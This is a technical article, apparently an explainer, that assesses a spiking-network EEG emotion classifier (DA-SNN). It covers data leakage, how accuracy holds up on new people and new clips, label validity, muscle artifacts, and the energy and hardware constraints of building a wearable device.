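Feature scaling can also let test data influence training. DA-SNN's spike encoding needs values within a fixed range. If the minimum and maximum used for scaling come from the whole dataset, the test recordings affect how the training data is scaled. The effect is usually small and easy to avoid. *MSCGC-KAN* multiplied all its recordings by a fixed 1/100 instead of calculating a scale from the data.

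Choosing the final network can have a larger effect. Engineers usually save several versions of a network during training, and the version with the best test score got that score partly by luck. If every version had a true accuracy of 80%, chance would typically shift a version's score on a 90-trial test by about 4 percentage points. The best of 20 independent versions would score about 8 points too high on average. Real versions resemble each other, so the error would be smaller. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* warns that tuning a network's settings on the test set causes the same kind of bias. Researchers can avoid both problems by making these choices with separate validation data.

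### How far accuracy falls on new people

For comparison, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested their Dynamic Graph Convolutional Neural Network on SEED and reported 90.4% accuracy in a subject-dependent test and 79.95% in a subject-independent one. The error rate roughly doubled, from 9.6% to about 20%, when the network classified emotions in people it hadn't been trained on.

Spiking networks also lose accuracy on new people. *Fractal Spiking Neural Network Scheme for EEG-Based Emotion Recognition* tested one spiking design on DREAMER. Its accuracy fell from 78.50% on familiar people to 70.53% on new ones for arousal, and from 80.92% to 75.12% for dominance. The researchers also ran competing methods under both protocols, because the original papers had tested them in different ways. Their design's advantage was clearest on familiar people, so a network that leads in one type of test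 won't necessarily lead in the other.

These drops of about 6 to 10 points are measured from subject-dependent scores. The drop from a random-window test can be larger, as a study of muscle signals shows. *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control* used one type of classifier to identify arm and hand movements from skin electrodes, and split the data in four different ways.

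| What the researchers kept separate | Their own recordings | Ninapro DB5 (a public dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| Random windows | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| Repetitions of a movement | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| Sessions, with the sensors removed and refitted | 84.7% | 82.3% |
| People | 80.2% | 74.5% |

On the researchers' own recordings, splitting windows randomly between training and testing gave an accuracy 7.7 points higher than keeping repetitions separate. Accuracy fell by 18.3 points, from 98.5% to 80.2%, when the system was tested on new people instead of random windows. The researchers used random windows in the first version of their paper and kept that result in the final version only to show how misleading it was.

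Muscle signals are stronger than EEG and more directly related to what the classifier identifies, so the exact figures don't carry over to emotion. But the causes of the decline are similar. Overlapping windows share data, refitted sensors sit in slightly different places, and people's bodies differ. With EEG, differences in skull thickness and in the folds of the cortex also change the pattern of voltages on the scalp from person to person.

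Leakage can have an even greater effect in medical studies. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* used recordings from 121 children to detect attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The accuracy of conventional methods fell by more than 24 percentage points when the researchers split the training and test data by child instead of by short EEG segment. A small convolutional network reached 72.7% accuracy on new children.

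A child's diagnosis is the same in every segment, so a program can get the diagnosis right by recognising the child. Recognising the person helps much less in an emotion test, because each participant watches clips from every category. The program would have to recognise the trial instead. The 24-point drop is therefore a reason to be cautious about random splits in general, but it doesn't indicate how much accuracy DA-SNN would lose.

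### Which test does the 96.85% belong to?

Neuroscience News reports the 96.85% figure without describing the test protocol, so it could come from any of the three tests, most likely a subject-dependent one. A score that high on new people would be about 17 points above the 2020 subject-independent result on SEED, and the team would have had good reason to present it as a major finding alongside the energy saving.

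If the team split the windows randomly, the 96.85% score is a poor measure of how well the system recognises emotion, because much of it could come from recognising trials. If the team kept trials separate, the score is a strong result for people who have supplied training data. Accuracy on new people would then be about 86%, assuming a drop as large as the one Song and colleagues found. That is only a rough estimate, since some networks transfer to new people better than others.

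The protocol also affects what a user would have to do. A system that worked on new people could be used immediately, but a subject-dependent system needs labelled recordings from each user before it can reach its reported accuracy. In the common SEED arrangement, the user would watch nine four-minute clips, about 36 minutes in total, while wearing 62 electrodes. They might have to repeat some of this if the system's accuracy dropped from one day to the next.

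Even if both teams split the data in the same way, the gap of 2.22 percentage points between DA-SNN and ELAI-SGCN would be weak evidence that DA-SNN is more accurate. A test with six clips for each of 15 people has 90 trials, and misclassifying two whole trials would lower the score by about that much. Having thousands of windows doesn't make the gap reliable, because windows from the same trial tend to be right or wrong together. The evidence would be stronger if DA-SNN scored higher for most participants.

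### Testing the system with noise

Neuroscience News gives no figures for DA-SNN's reported robustness to random (Gaussian) noise, slow drift and muscle interference. Robustness depends heavily on how strong the noise is, where it enters the system and whether the network had trained on similar noise.

Researchers usually describe the strength of noise by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(*P*(signal) / *P*(noise))

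At 10 decibels, the signal has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 decibels the two are equal. Gaussian noise is random, with small values more common than large ones, and in most tests its power is spread evenly across frequencies.

In the earlier entropy example, powers of 14, 2, 2 and 2 square microvolts gave an entropy of 0.68. Noise at 10 decibels has a total power of 2 square microvolts, and if it adds 0.5 to each band, the entropy rises to 0.73. Noise at 0 decibels adds 5 to each band and raises the entropy to 0.92, because the powers become much more even.

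With the simple ten-step rule for spike times, entropies of 0.68 and 0.73 both produce a spike at step 3 after rounding, so the weaker noise has no effect on this input. The stronger noise moves the spike to step 1. A spiking network with coarse time steps could therefore be unaffected by weak noise and then get much worse as the noise increases. A useful test would measure accuracy at several noise levels, since a single level wouldn't show this pattern.

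The result would also be different if the team added noise to the entropy values instead of the raw EEG. The entropy calculation would no longer smooth the noise, and the test would cover only the gate, the spike encoding and the network.

Slow drift is a gradual rise or fall in voltage, often caused by sweat or by changes at the electrode. Most of its power is below 1 cycle per second, outside the standard frequency bands, so a system that uses only those bands is partly protected from it. But if the voltage climbs steadily by 50 microvolts during a one-second window, a basic Fourier transform treats the sudden return at the end as part of the signal, which adds a wave of about 4 microvolts at 4 cycles per second, in the theta band. Subtracting the straight-line trend first prevents this. A network such as EEGNet, which takes raw EEG, receives the entire drift unless a filter removes it.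 DA-SNN's advantage here could therefore come from better signal preparation, and EEGNet might do just as well with the same preparation.

Muscle interference is harder to remove because much of it falls in the beta and gamma bands. Researchers can record people clenching their jaws or frowning and add those signals to clean EEG, or they can add random noise at similar frequencies. They normally add the same amount to every emotion category, but in real recordings people may smile more during cheerful films. A classifier that had learned to rely on the muscle signals from smiling could make mistakes when the wearer is chewing.

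Computer-generated noise can also be easier to average out than the disturbances caused by a wearer's movement. Test programs often add independent random noise to each electrode, which a network can reduce by combining electrodes. Averaging 62 of them makes this noise about eight times smaller. When someone turns their head and pulls on a cable, the movement disturbs many electrodes at once, and averaging removes much less.

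A person walking at two steps per second can also create voltage changes at 2 cycles per second and at multiples of that, including 4 and 6, which fall in the theta band. Electrodes can slide to a new position or lose contact. If an electrode slid, its value would be in the wrong place on DA-SNN's grid, and the signal might not look noisy.

In the study of muscle signals, one such disturbance, removing the sensors and refitting them for a new session, lowered accuracy by 6.1 percentage points compared with keeping repetitions separate. The DA-SNN researchers could run a similar test by recording the same people on different days, both sitting and walking, and training only on the first day's seated recordings. Using new film clips on the later days would prevent the network from benefiting from clips used in training.

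## Is the classifier detecting emotion?

DA-SNN's score on SEED measures how often it identified the type of film clip a person was watching. The person may not have felt the emotion the clip was meant to evoke, and the EEG may differ between clips for reasons other than emotion. Comedies and tragedies, for example, sound different, hold people's attention differently and make viewers move their faces differently.

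### What the labels record

*Analysis of EEG Signals and Facial Expressions for Continuous Emotion Detection* (Soleymani, Asghari-Esfeden et al., 2016) distinguishes between the emotion a film-maker intends, the emotion most viewers would have and the emotion an individual feels. SEED's clip-based labels record an intended emotion. According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Stimuli and Experiment*, which describes the dataset, its creators looked for clips that would each evoke a single target emotion. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their reactions after every clip, but their answers don't affect the labels, so the EEG of someone bored by a comedy is still labelled "positive".

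Researchers who use SEED sometimes describe its labels differently. *Physiological Prior-Driven Label Enhancement for Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026) states that they come from each viewer's self-report. If so, a high score would be much better evidence that a classifier detects feelings.

Screening the clips makes it more likely that viewers feel the intended emotion. For *Investigating EEG-Based Functional Connectivity Patterns for Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2020), 20 volunteers rated a pool of clips from 0 to 5 on how well each evoked its emotion. The researchers kept nine clips for each of five emotions, all averaging at least 3. The emotions and the number of clips match those of SEED-V. But a clip would average 3 even if 12 volunteers gave it 5 and the other eight gave it 0. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's newer *SEED-VII* includes each viewer's own score for how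 well a clip worked, so researchers can leave out clips that didn't work for that viewer.

When labels come from viewers' own ratings, as in DEAP and DREAMER, they depend on a threshold. *Brain-Token Learning* (2026) follows a common rule for DEAP's nine-point scale, labeling valence ratings above 5 "positive" and all others "negative".

Suppose a viewer rates three music videos 4.9, 5.1 and 9. The threshold of 5 puts the first two in opposite classes, although their ratings are almost the same, and groups the second and third together as "positive". If the viewer's ratings typically varied by 0.5 from day to day, the video rated 4.9 would have about a 42% chance of being rated above 5 on another day. Some classification errors near the threshold are therefore due more to the labels than to the classifier.

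The threshold also varies between studies. *Multi-dataset Joint Pre-training of Emotional EEG Enables Generalizable Affective Computing* (2025) splits DEAP's ratings at the median instead. If the median were 6, the ratings of 4.9 and 5.1 would both be "low".

Self-reports also have weaknesses. Soleymani and colleagues point out that social factors affect what people report; men, for example, are less likely to report fear. A single rating also has to cover a whole clip, even if the viewer's feelings changed while watching it.

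### Comparing both kinds of label

In *MAD*, Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested the same EEG recordings against both kinds of label. Eighteen people watched 16 clips while wearing 14 electrodes, then reported what they had felt. Fifty other people had already labelled the clips. For each participant, the researchers trained a standard classifier on the first ten clips and tested it on the last six.

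| Number of categories | Accuracy with clip labels | Accuracy with viewers' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 88.8% | 69.3% |
| Four | 90.8% | 40.7% |

The four-category results complicate what looks like strong evidence that EEG classifiers detect the clip better than the feeling. The two sets of labels agreed for 88.9% of samples. If they agreed as often in the test clips, a classifier that matched 90.8% of the clip labels must also have matched at least 79.7% of the viewers' reports. Yet the classifier trained on those reports matched only 40.7% of them, and only 47.9% when the researchers counted just the samples where the two labels agreed. Much of the gap must therefore come from training. With only ten training clips per person, a few unusual reports could leave a category with hardly any examples.

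Three of the four "sad" clips came from the same film, *Aftershock*, which may also have made the clip labels easier to learn. A classifier could have learned to recognise responses to that film's look or music rather than sadness.

### Three accounts of emotion

Psychologists disagree about what an emotion is, and so about what a classifier could find in the brain.

Supporters of basic emotion theory, including Paul Ekman, hold that evolution gave all humans a small set of distinct emotions. Each prepares the body for a recurring kind of situation, as fear does for danger, and has its own typical expression and bodily changes. NEMAR's *FACED*, which describes the FACED dataset, takes anger, fear, disgust and sadness from Ekman's list. Basic emotion theory predicts a pattern for fear that is recognisable across people and situations, although the pattern might involve activity in deep brain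 areas that scalp electrodes can barely detect.

Dimensional models describe feelings by their position on a few scales. James Russell's circumplex model uses valence (pleasantness) and arousal (activation), and *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) notes that researchers often interpret DEAP's ratings this way. Supporters argue that these scales capture most of the variation between emotions and depend less on language than named emotions do. Polish, for example, has no exact translation of "disgust", as Soleymani and colleagues point out. If dimensional models are right, brain signals should change gradually with valence or arousal. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so they needn't have separate patterns.

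Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that the brain constantly predicts what the body will need and interprets bodily sensations using concepts learned from experience and culture. A racing heart can be part of fear on a cliff path or excitement at a concert. On this view, fear is a category of varied events that need not share a brain pattern. Supporters of the theory accept that a classifier can work well within an experiment, but they regard the pattern it learns as a statistical summary of the events in that experiment.

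A high score on SEED fits all three accounts, because the dataset's participants had similar backgrounds and watched the same clips in the same laboratory. A better test would be to train a classifier on fear felt during films and try it on people waiting for an operation. Basic emotion theory predicts the classifier would still recognise fear. A dimensional model predicts it would recognise an unpleasant, activated state but might confuse fear with anger. The theory of constructed emotion predicts it would often fail, because the two situations produce different kinds of fear.

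### Recognising the clip

*Dynamic-Attention-based EEG State Transition Modeling for Emotion Recognition* (Shen, Gan and colleagues, 2024) reported 88.1% accuracy on SEED for people who had supplied no training data. Its conventional network, DAEST, learned to produce similar internal values for different people watching the same clip. But the training and test data covered the same clips, and each SEED clip has only one label, so identifying the clip is enough to determine the label.

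Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, retested DAEST and two related networks, CLISA and MSHCL. They tested whether a simple linear classifier could identify which of SEED's 15 clips a person was watching from a network's internal values. It was right 40.3% of the time for CLISA and 43.9% for DAEST. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time, and knowing only the emotion category would raise this to 20%, because each category has five clips. Both networks had therefore captured details of individual clips.

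The researchers then retrained the final stage of each network without some of the clips. They tested the networks on new people, using either clips used in training or the ones left out. The table shows the results for telling positive from negative clips in FACED, where guessing gives 50%.

| Network | Clips used in training | Unseen clips | Unseen clips, after training on scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
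| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

The networks still scored around 60% with scrambled labels, which contain no information about emotion, because their published programs keep whichever version does best on the test data. On unseen clips, CLISA and DAEST did about as well with scrambled labels as with real ones, so there is little sign that they recognised emotion. MSHCL did 15.6 percentage points better with the real labels, so it had learned something about positive and negative clips that also applied to new people and new clips.

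After correcting for this selection effect, Xu and Plataniotis found that unseen clips lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for MSHCL, 17.9 for CLISA and 26.1 for DAEST. On SEED, CLISA and DAEST each lost about 12 points. Both had scored about 85% on SEED when the researchers reran them, so their accuracy on unseen clips might be about 73%, well above the 33% expected from guessing. This estimate is rough because the researchers measured the loss from a different starting point. They left MSHCL out of the SEED test because its published code reached only 48.19%, not the 89.3% its developers had reported.

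The true drop in performance on new clips could be larger, because the earlier stages of each network had trained on every clip. But some of the drop may not come from memorising clips. Even a classifier that does detect emotion might do worse on a new, tender clip if the positive clips in its training were funny. The largest drop was 44.4 points, for DAEST on FACED's nine emotions. Each of those tests covered only three emotions, the same three that had lost training clips, so the network may have had too few examples of them.

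DA-SNN may depend less on recognising clips than these networks do. They all learned by matching people who were watching the same clip, which could have encouraged them to store details of it, although Xu and Plataniotis didn't test this. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2025) trained a network on SEED's emotion labels, and its internal values grouped the recordings by emotion without clearly separating the clips. Training it to tell the clips apart instead still placed clips with the same emotion close together. Those clips may have evoked similar feelings or just looked and sounded alike.

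*EEG-World* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about the memorisation argument. The model forecasts a viewer's EEG from the video, and researchers used its forecasts to work out which of 394 clips someone had watched. This identified the right clip 0.8% of the time from a single viewing, compared with 0.25% for guessing. Combining all the viewings of a clip raised the figure to 3.8%. The power in each frequency band during one viewing therefore contains only a little information about which clip was watched. Identifying the clip is easier for a network trained on SEED, though, because there are only 15 clips and the network has many labelled examples of each.

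How much this problem matters for DA-SNN depends on the test protocol. If the team used the common split of nine training clips and six test clips, the network couldn't have succeeded by remembering individual clips. But six test clips include only two per category, which is too few to show whether the network would recognise positive and negative clips in general.

### Boredom and drowsiness

Neutral clips, such as the landscape documentary extracts in *MAD*, can bore viewers and make them drowsy, while a comedy or a horror film is more likely to keep them alert. Drowsiness often strengthens theta and alpha waves, so a classifier could separate neutral clips from the rest without detecting how pleasant the viewer felt.

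A classifier that recognised every neutral clip from the viewer's drowsiness, and guessed between positive and negative for the rest, would score 67% on SEED. Drowsiness alone can't explain DA-SNN's 96.85%, but it could make the three-way task much easier. Accuracy on just the positive and negative clips would be more informative. Researchers could also ask viewers how interesting they found each clip, and include gripping neutral clips and slow, pleasant ones.

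### Facial muscles

*High-Frequency Electroencephalographic Activity in Left Temporal Area Is Associated with Pleasant Emotion* puts muscle signals at 20 to 300 cycles per second, a range that covers the gamma band and part of the beta band. These signals are spread over many frequencies, so they can raise spectral entropy as random noise does. DA-SNN's features could therefore change when a person smiles.

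Muscle signals carry information about emotion. According to *A short review and primer on electromyography in human computer interaction applications* (2016), researchers measure how pleasant a feeling is by recording the cheek muscle used in smiling, the brow muscle used in frowning and the muscle around the eye. The recordings can reveal activity too slight to see. In an extreme example from *emg2face* (2026), clenching the teeth produced strong muscle signals although the face hardly moved. Asking participants to keep a straight face therefore wouldn't eliminate these signals.

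Soleymani and colleagues tested how much of the emotional information in EEG comes from the face. They used 32 electrodes and a camera to record 28 people watching short videos. Five annotators watched the face recordings and used a joystick to rate, moment by moment, how pleasant each person's expression looked. The researchers trained networks to predict these ratings. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with the ratings when the network used EEG and 0.48 when it used facial movements, where 1 would be a perfect match. Combining the two didn't improve on facial movements alone.

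The researchers also checked whether past values of one signal helped predict the other. Facial movements helped predict EEG in 54% of tests, while EEG helped predict facial movements in 28%. They concluded that most of the useful emotional information in the EEG came from facial muscles.

The study's design favoured the face, because the ratings were based on the face and the researchers had chosen 239 of 540 recordings for visible expressions. But facial movements also outperformed EEG when the researchers used ratings of the videos instead. EEG contained some information the face tracker missed, particularly in the gamma band, where 81% of the features made a statistically significant contribution. The researchers couldn't tell whether this information came from the brain or from muscle movements too small for the tracker. Muscle interference is strong in the gamma band, so small movements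 are a plausible explanation.

Other experiments suggest a smaller effect. *Affection of facial artifacts caused by micro-expressions on electroencephalography signals* examined very slight, brief facial expressions in 68 students. In a similar statistical test, muscle activity affected 11.5% of the EEG signals on average, and 3.7% after the researchers cleaned the recordings.

In *Automatic Artifact Removal from Electroencephalogram Data Based on A Priori Artifact Information*, cleaning the EEG raised the average accuracy of classifying people's responses to emotional pictures. If the classifiers had depended entirely on muscle activity, cleaning should have made them much worse. For some participants, accuracy stayed the same or fell. The researchers suggest that the cleaning may have removed information related to emotion, or that some people involuntarily tensed their muscles when they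 looked at the pictures.

A classifier that detects smiles could still be useful, but a camera or an electrode on the cheek would be a simpler way to detect them. Such a classifier would also lose the main advantage supporters claim for brain signals, that people can't easily fake them.

### Evidence for a signal from the brain

Some findings suggest that the signal comes from the brain rather than from muscles. In the study of left temporal activity, high-frequency EEG was stronger on the left side during pleasant clips. The researchers argue that muscles did not cause this, because muscle interference was slightly more common during unpleasant clips and lasting muscle tension would normally affect both sides of the head. They also argue that tension would be more likely with unpleasant feelings, but this is less convincing because people smile when they are amused.

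Guo and colleagues found that EEG alone classified emotion better than recordings of muscle activity, eye movements and heartbeats combined. They had cleaned the EEG beforehand, which makes muscle activity a less likely explanation for its better performance. But they used 14 EEG electrodes and only three muscle channels, so the EEG may have picked up muscle activity that those channels missed.

Shen and colleagues cite research on microstates, patterns of voltage across the scalp that last tens of milliseconds. One study of people watching music videos linked two of these patterns, C and D, to arousal and valence. Another found that patterns B and C were the most useful for telling emotions apart. Both studies suggest that emotion affects the timing of brain activity, but only pattern C appears in both findings.

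Some signals also appear to be similar across people. In *MAD*, the best method reached 67.9% accuracy on new people with four equally common categories, where guessing would get 25%. Those people had watched the same clips as the people in the training data, so the classifier could have earned part of its score by recognising the clip. MSHCL's result on FACED is stronger evidence, since both the people and the clips were new. But smiles are also similar across people and clips, so that result doesn't show that the signal came from the brain.

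These experiments make it likely that EEG recordings contain some information about how pleasant an experience is. They provide much weaker evidence that each emotion has a distinct brain pattern, and they don't show how much of the information comes from muscles. A stronger experiment would test new people on new clips, record their facial muscles separately, and check whether the EEG predicts the viewers' own reports better than the muscle recordings do.

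### What DA-SNN's tests support

The SEED result supports the claim that DA-SNN can sort laboratory EEG recordings by the type of film clip the viewer was watching. Neuroscience News makes the stronger claim that the system decodes emotional states. The tests on DEAP and DREAMER come closer to supporting that claim because they use viewers' ratings, so those scores deserve more attention than the 96.85%.

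Even with DEAP and DREAMER, recognising the clip can improve accuracy. If 80% of viewers rate a clip as pleasant, a program that recognises it and always answers "pleasant" will be right 80% of the time. It would be wrong about the other 20%, so DA-SNN's accuracy on viewers who disagreed with the majority would be a good test of whether it detects emotion or recognises the clip.

Claims about monitoring someone's mood would need evidence from ordinary life. Researchers could record people's EEG during normal activities and ask them six times a day for two weeks how pleasant and how activated they felt, which would produce 84 reports per person. They could train the system on the first week and test it on the second. The system would have to do better than a program that always gave the person's most common answer and predictions based on the time of day, the person's movements and their facial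 muscles.

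## How far is this from a wearable device?

DA-SNN uses so little energy that it would barely affect a headband's battery life. The amplifiers and the radio each use thousands of times more energy. A product would still need comfortable electrodes, calibration for each wearer and a custom chip.

### An energy budget for a headband

A small 100 milliamp-hour, 3.7-volt battery holds about 1,330 joules. Classifying once a second for a whole day, or 86,400 inferences, would use 0.23 joules with DA-SNN and about 9 joules with EEGNet.

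*BioGAP-Ultra* (Frey, Spacone and colleagues, 2025) reports the measured power drawn by each part of an EEG headband with 16 dry electrodes. The table adds figures for the two classifiers and the FPGA, and leaves out the headband's optical pulse sensor, which an emotion monitor might not need.

| Part | Average power (milliwatts) | Energy per day (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| EEG amplifiers and converters | 18.7 | 1,616 |
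| Small amplifiers at the electrodes | 2.8 | 242 |
| Radio and control | 8.1 | 700 |
| Motion sensor | 0.06 | 5 |
| DA-SNN, once a second | 0.00266 | 0.23 |
| EEGNet, once a second | 0.106 | 9.2 |
| Zynq-7020 when idle (assumed) | 100 | 8,640 |

The last row uses a typical estimate from design software, because Neuroscience News gives no idle power for the FPGA.

Without a classifier, the headband draws about 29.7 milliwatts and the battery lasts about 12.5 hours. Adding DA-SNN shortens the battery life by 4 seconds, and adding EEGNet shortens it by less than 3 minutes, provided the classifier's circuit draws nothing between inferences. On a Zynq-7020 that idles at 100 milliwatts, the battery would last less than 3 hours with either network.

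Low-power processors have far lower idle power. The wearable system in *NanoHydra* (2025) draws 24 milliwatts when computing and 0.15 milliwatts in sleep mode. Even so, a full day in sleep mode would use about 13 joules, more than a day of EEGNet inferences.

These figures don't support the claim that inference keeps emotion classifiers out of wearables, at least for a network as small as EEGNet. The claim is more accurate for larger networks on ordinary processors. In *EEG2MCU*, Yukawa, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2026) ran a network with 1.5 million parameters on a microcontroller, a small, cheap processor, using 19 of SEED's electrodes. Each four-second window took 289 millijoules, or 72 milliwatts on average. Adding that load to the headband would cut its battery life to about three and a half hours. With all 62 electrodes, the microcontroller took 5 seconds to process 4 seconds of EEG,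 so it couldn't keep up.

### When cheap inference matters

Some devices have to make decisions much more often than once a second. *ReplaceNet* describes a spiking network that would replace a group of living nerve cells and must produce its output within a millisecond. Its designers also used a Zynq-7020 as a step towards an implantable chip. Emotions don't change quickly enough to need 1,000 inferences a second, but at that rate DA-SNN would draw 2.7 milliwatts and EEGNet would draw 106, if EEGNet could run that fast.

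Implants have to use much less power than headbands because their heat warms the surrounding tissue and replacing a battery may require surgery. According to Luterbacher, EPFL's whole LogSync chip uses less than 200 microwatts. Running DA-SNN once a second would use about 1% of that, while EEGNet would use more than half. At ten inferences a second, EEGNet would use five times the 200 microwatts.

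Running inference on the device can also save energy because the raw data doesn't have to be transmitted. Sixteen electrodes, sampled 500 times a second at 24 bits per sample, produce 192,000 bits a second. According to Yukawa and colleagues, Bluetooth uses more than 15 nanojoules per bit, so sending one second of EEG takes about 2,900 microjoules. That is more than 1,000 times the energy of a DA-SNN inference and 27 times that of an EEGNet inference, so either network could save energy this way.

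Radio and control use 8.1 milliwatts in the headband but 2.5 in Frey and colleagues' chest band, which has a single electrode channel and sends much less data. If sending only emotion labels cut the headband's radio and control power to the same level, its battery would last nearly three hours longer. *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming* (2025) compares the two approaches for a heart-monitoring patch and also considers a compromise in which the patch uploads data only when its model finds an anomaly.

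A more efficient radio could change the comparison. Yukawa and colleagues cite a figure of less than 100 picojoules per bit for Wi-R, a short-range technology, from a white paper by one of their co-authors on a company blog. At 100 picojoules per bit, sending a second of raw EEG would take 19 microjoules, which is less than EEGNet uses to classify it. DA-SNN would still use less, at 2.66 microjoules, but the device would also need energy to calculate the entropy features.

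That calculation can use more energy than the network. Frey and colleagues report that the low-power processor in their headband performs 16.7 million floating-point operations per millijoule when computing Fourier transforms. A transform of 1,024 samples needs about 51,000 operations, so transforming the signals from 16 electrodes would take about 49 microjoules, 18 times as much as a DA-SNN inference. Sending the raw signal by Wi-R would then use less energy than classifying it on the headband. A dedicated circuit for the transform could reverse this result. For a Bluetooth headband, 49 microjoules a second is still negligible.

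### Using fewer electrodes

The 62 electrodes used in SEED's recordings are impractical for everyday use. Laboratories usually put conductive gel under each electrode to fill the gap between metal and skin, which takes time and means the wearer has to wash their hair afterward. Dry electrodes touch the skin directly, often with small pins that reach through the hair. Their contact is less secure, so they pick up more electrical interference and noise from movement.

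The headband that Frey and colleagues built has an amplifier at each electrode, which makes the signal less likely to pick up interference along the wire. It can also check each electrode's contact with the skin by sending a small square wave through the skin and measuring how much of it arrives. The main amplifiers add only 0.47 microvolts of noise between 0.5 and 100 cycles per second, which meets the standard for clinical EEG. The electrodes are therefore more likely than the electronics to limit signal quality.

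Removing electrodes also saves power. The difference between the headband and the chest band suggests that each extra channel adds about 1.2 milliwatts, so removing one electrode would save about 11 times as much power as replacing EEGNet with DA-SNN. A headband with 62 such channels would run for only about four hours on the 100 milliamp-hour battery.

Accuracy depends on which electrodes remain. When Yukawa and colleagues tested one network on SEED, it reached 78.1% with all 62 electrodes, 73.4% with 19 chosen for their influence on its output, and only 61.9% with the standard 19 that hospitals use. They split the windows randomly, so all these scores may be inflated. The best electrodes for SEED also may not be the best for other recordings.

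The most useful signals were in the beta and gamma bands, from the forehead and the sides of the head. The brow and jaw muscles lie under the same areas, so a small headband could depend on muscle activity even more than a full cap does.

*GAPses* (2024) describes smart glasses with dry electrodes that can record EEG from six places at the temples and two behind the ears. Their circuit board weighs 6 grams. People might wear such glasses all day, but the electrodes cover only a small part of the head. With eight electrodes, most of DA-SNN's two-dimensional grid would be empty, and the team would have to retrain the network. DA-SNN's score on DREAMER, which uses 14 electrodes, would be a better guide to how well a wearable version would work than its score on SEED.

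### Movement and errors

Wearable EEG equipment can work well in a laboratory without being ready for daily life. Frey and colleagues tested their headband on a person sitting about 60 centimetres from a flickering monitor. A light that flickers 7.5 times a second produces a brain response at the same frequency, and the headband could reliably detect such responses from three seconds of EEG. This is good evidence that the dry electrodes record brain activity. Detecting these responses is easier than recognising emotion, though, because the researchers knew which frequency to look for and the person was sitting still.

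The device could use a motion sensor to identify and discard EEG recorded during movement. The headband's sensor uses only 0.06 milliwatts, so it would hardly affect the battery. But the remaining data would come mostly from quiet periods, so a daily mood summary could miss how the wearer felt while walking, talking or doing housework.

If DA-SNN kept its 96.85% accuracy outside the laboratory and classified once a second, it would still give about 2,700 wrong labels a day. A device could remove many isolated errors by using the most common label in each minute, but that wouldn't help if a loose electrode caused the same error for an hour.

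Seizure-detection researchers often report false alarms per day for this reason. *Hybrid Spike-Encoded Spiking Neural Networks for Real-Time EEG Seizure Detection* reports 0.62 false alarms a day for its better network and 94.7% accuracy on short windows. The researchers ran the network on an ordinary processor and didn't measure its energy use on neuromorphic hardware. An emotion monitor needs a similar measure, such as how many times a day it wrongly reports that someone's mood has worsened.

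In *Neuromorphic Technologies for Neuroengineering*, Sun, Mu and colleagues (2026) reviewed brain-inspired hardware for wearables and implants and found that most of the evidence came from device demonstrations and proof-of-concept studies. They also warned that movement, shifting sensors and differences between users can make event-driven sensors report events that didn't happen.

### Calibration for each wearer

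DA-SNN would probably need some labelled EEG from each new wearer to reach its reported accuracy. Engineers could shorten this calibration by retraining only the network's last layer. If 100 neurons fed three output neurons, the device would have to adjust 300 weights. The wearer would still have to supply the labels, by watching emotional clips or by reporting their feelings during the day.

The device could ask the wearer for a few new labels every morning to correct for small shifts each time they refit the headband, but many people would soon stop answering. It could also adjust the range of its entropy values without labels. That would correct for a general shift in the signal, but not for a change in which electrodes carry useful information.

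The chip also must store the personal weights. *Personalized Spiking Neural Networks with Ferroelectric Synapses for EEG Signal Processing* (2026) explores ferroelectric devices, which can hold a value without power. Sun and colleagues caution that experimental memory devices of this general kind can vary from one to the next and drift over time, so the hardware may need its own calibration.

### From an FPGA to a custom chip

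The FPGA's idle power is the strongest reason to make a custom chip. Switching the Zynq-7020 off between inferences would save power but erase its configuration. Reloading the configuration, which is about 4 megabytes, typically takes around 30 milliseconds. At 100 milliwatts, that would use 3,000 microjoules, more than 1,000 times the energy of the inference. A custom chip's circuit is permanent, so the chip can disconnect most of its power and restart quickly.

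Much of the circuit's code could carry over. Engineers would have to replace the FPGA's ready-made memory and multiplication blocks with versions from the chip manufacturer, and design the clock networks and power switches themselves. They would then check that every signal arrives on time across the expected range of temperatures and voltages. The handshake between the two clock domains needs particular care, because a fault there might appear only once in millions of transfers. The 2022 asynchronous chip that Zhu and colleagues described suggests that the institute already has some of the necessary experience.

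Designers also have to decide whether the weights can change after manufacture. Building them permanently into the circuit would save space and energy but prevent calibration. Rewritable memory allows weights tuned to each wearer and later corrections, but it takes more space and may leak current.

A chip that contained only DA-SNN would leave the headband's largest power demands unchanged. Putting efficient amplifiers, converters and feature extraction on the same chip could save more power. Sun and colleagues stress that engineers can't judge a neuromorphic processor separately from these circuits, which can take a substantial share of the power and space. The Beijing prototype can't show how well the circuits would work, because an FPGA's programmable logic can't reproduce a sensitive analogue amplifier.

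### Other chips for brain signals

Several manufactured chips are further along in some of these ways. *Neuromorphic Deployment of Spiking Neural Networks for Cognitive Load Classification* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used DYNAP-SE, a chip with analogue neurons. CenBRAIN, a laboratory at Westlake University in China, built NeuroSEED, a recording chip. The table also includes LogSync and a chip described in Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026).

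| Chip | What it takes in | What it produces | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogSync | Signals from electrodes in the brain | Cognitive or emotional state, and triggers for stimulation | Earlier human recordings, and experiments in rats |
| DYNAP-SE | EEG and eye-tracking features | Level of mental workload | An existing dataset from an air traffic control task |
| NeuroSEED | Electrical signals from nerve cells | Detected nerve spikes, sent by radio | Recordings from living brains |
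| Peking University chip | Data for modelling the brain's shape | A three-dimensional surface of the brain | Reconstruction of brain surfaces |

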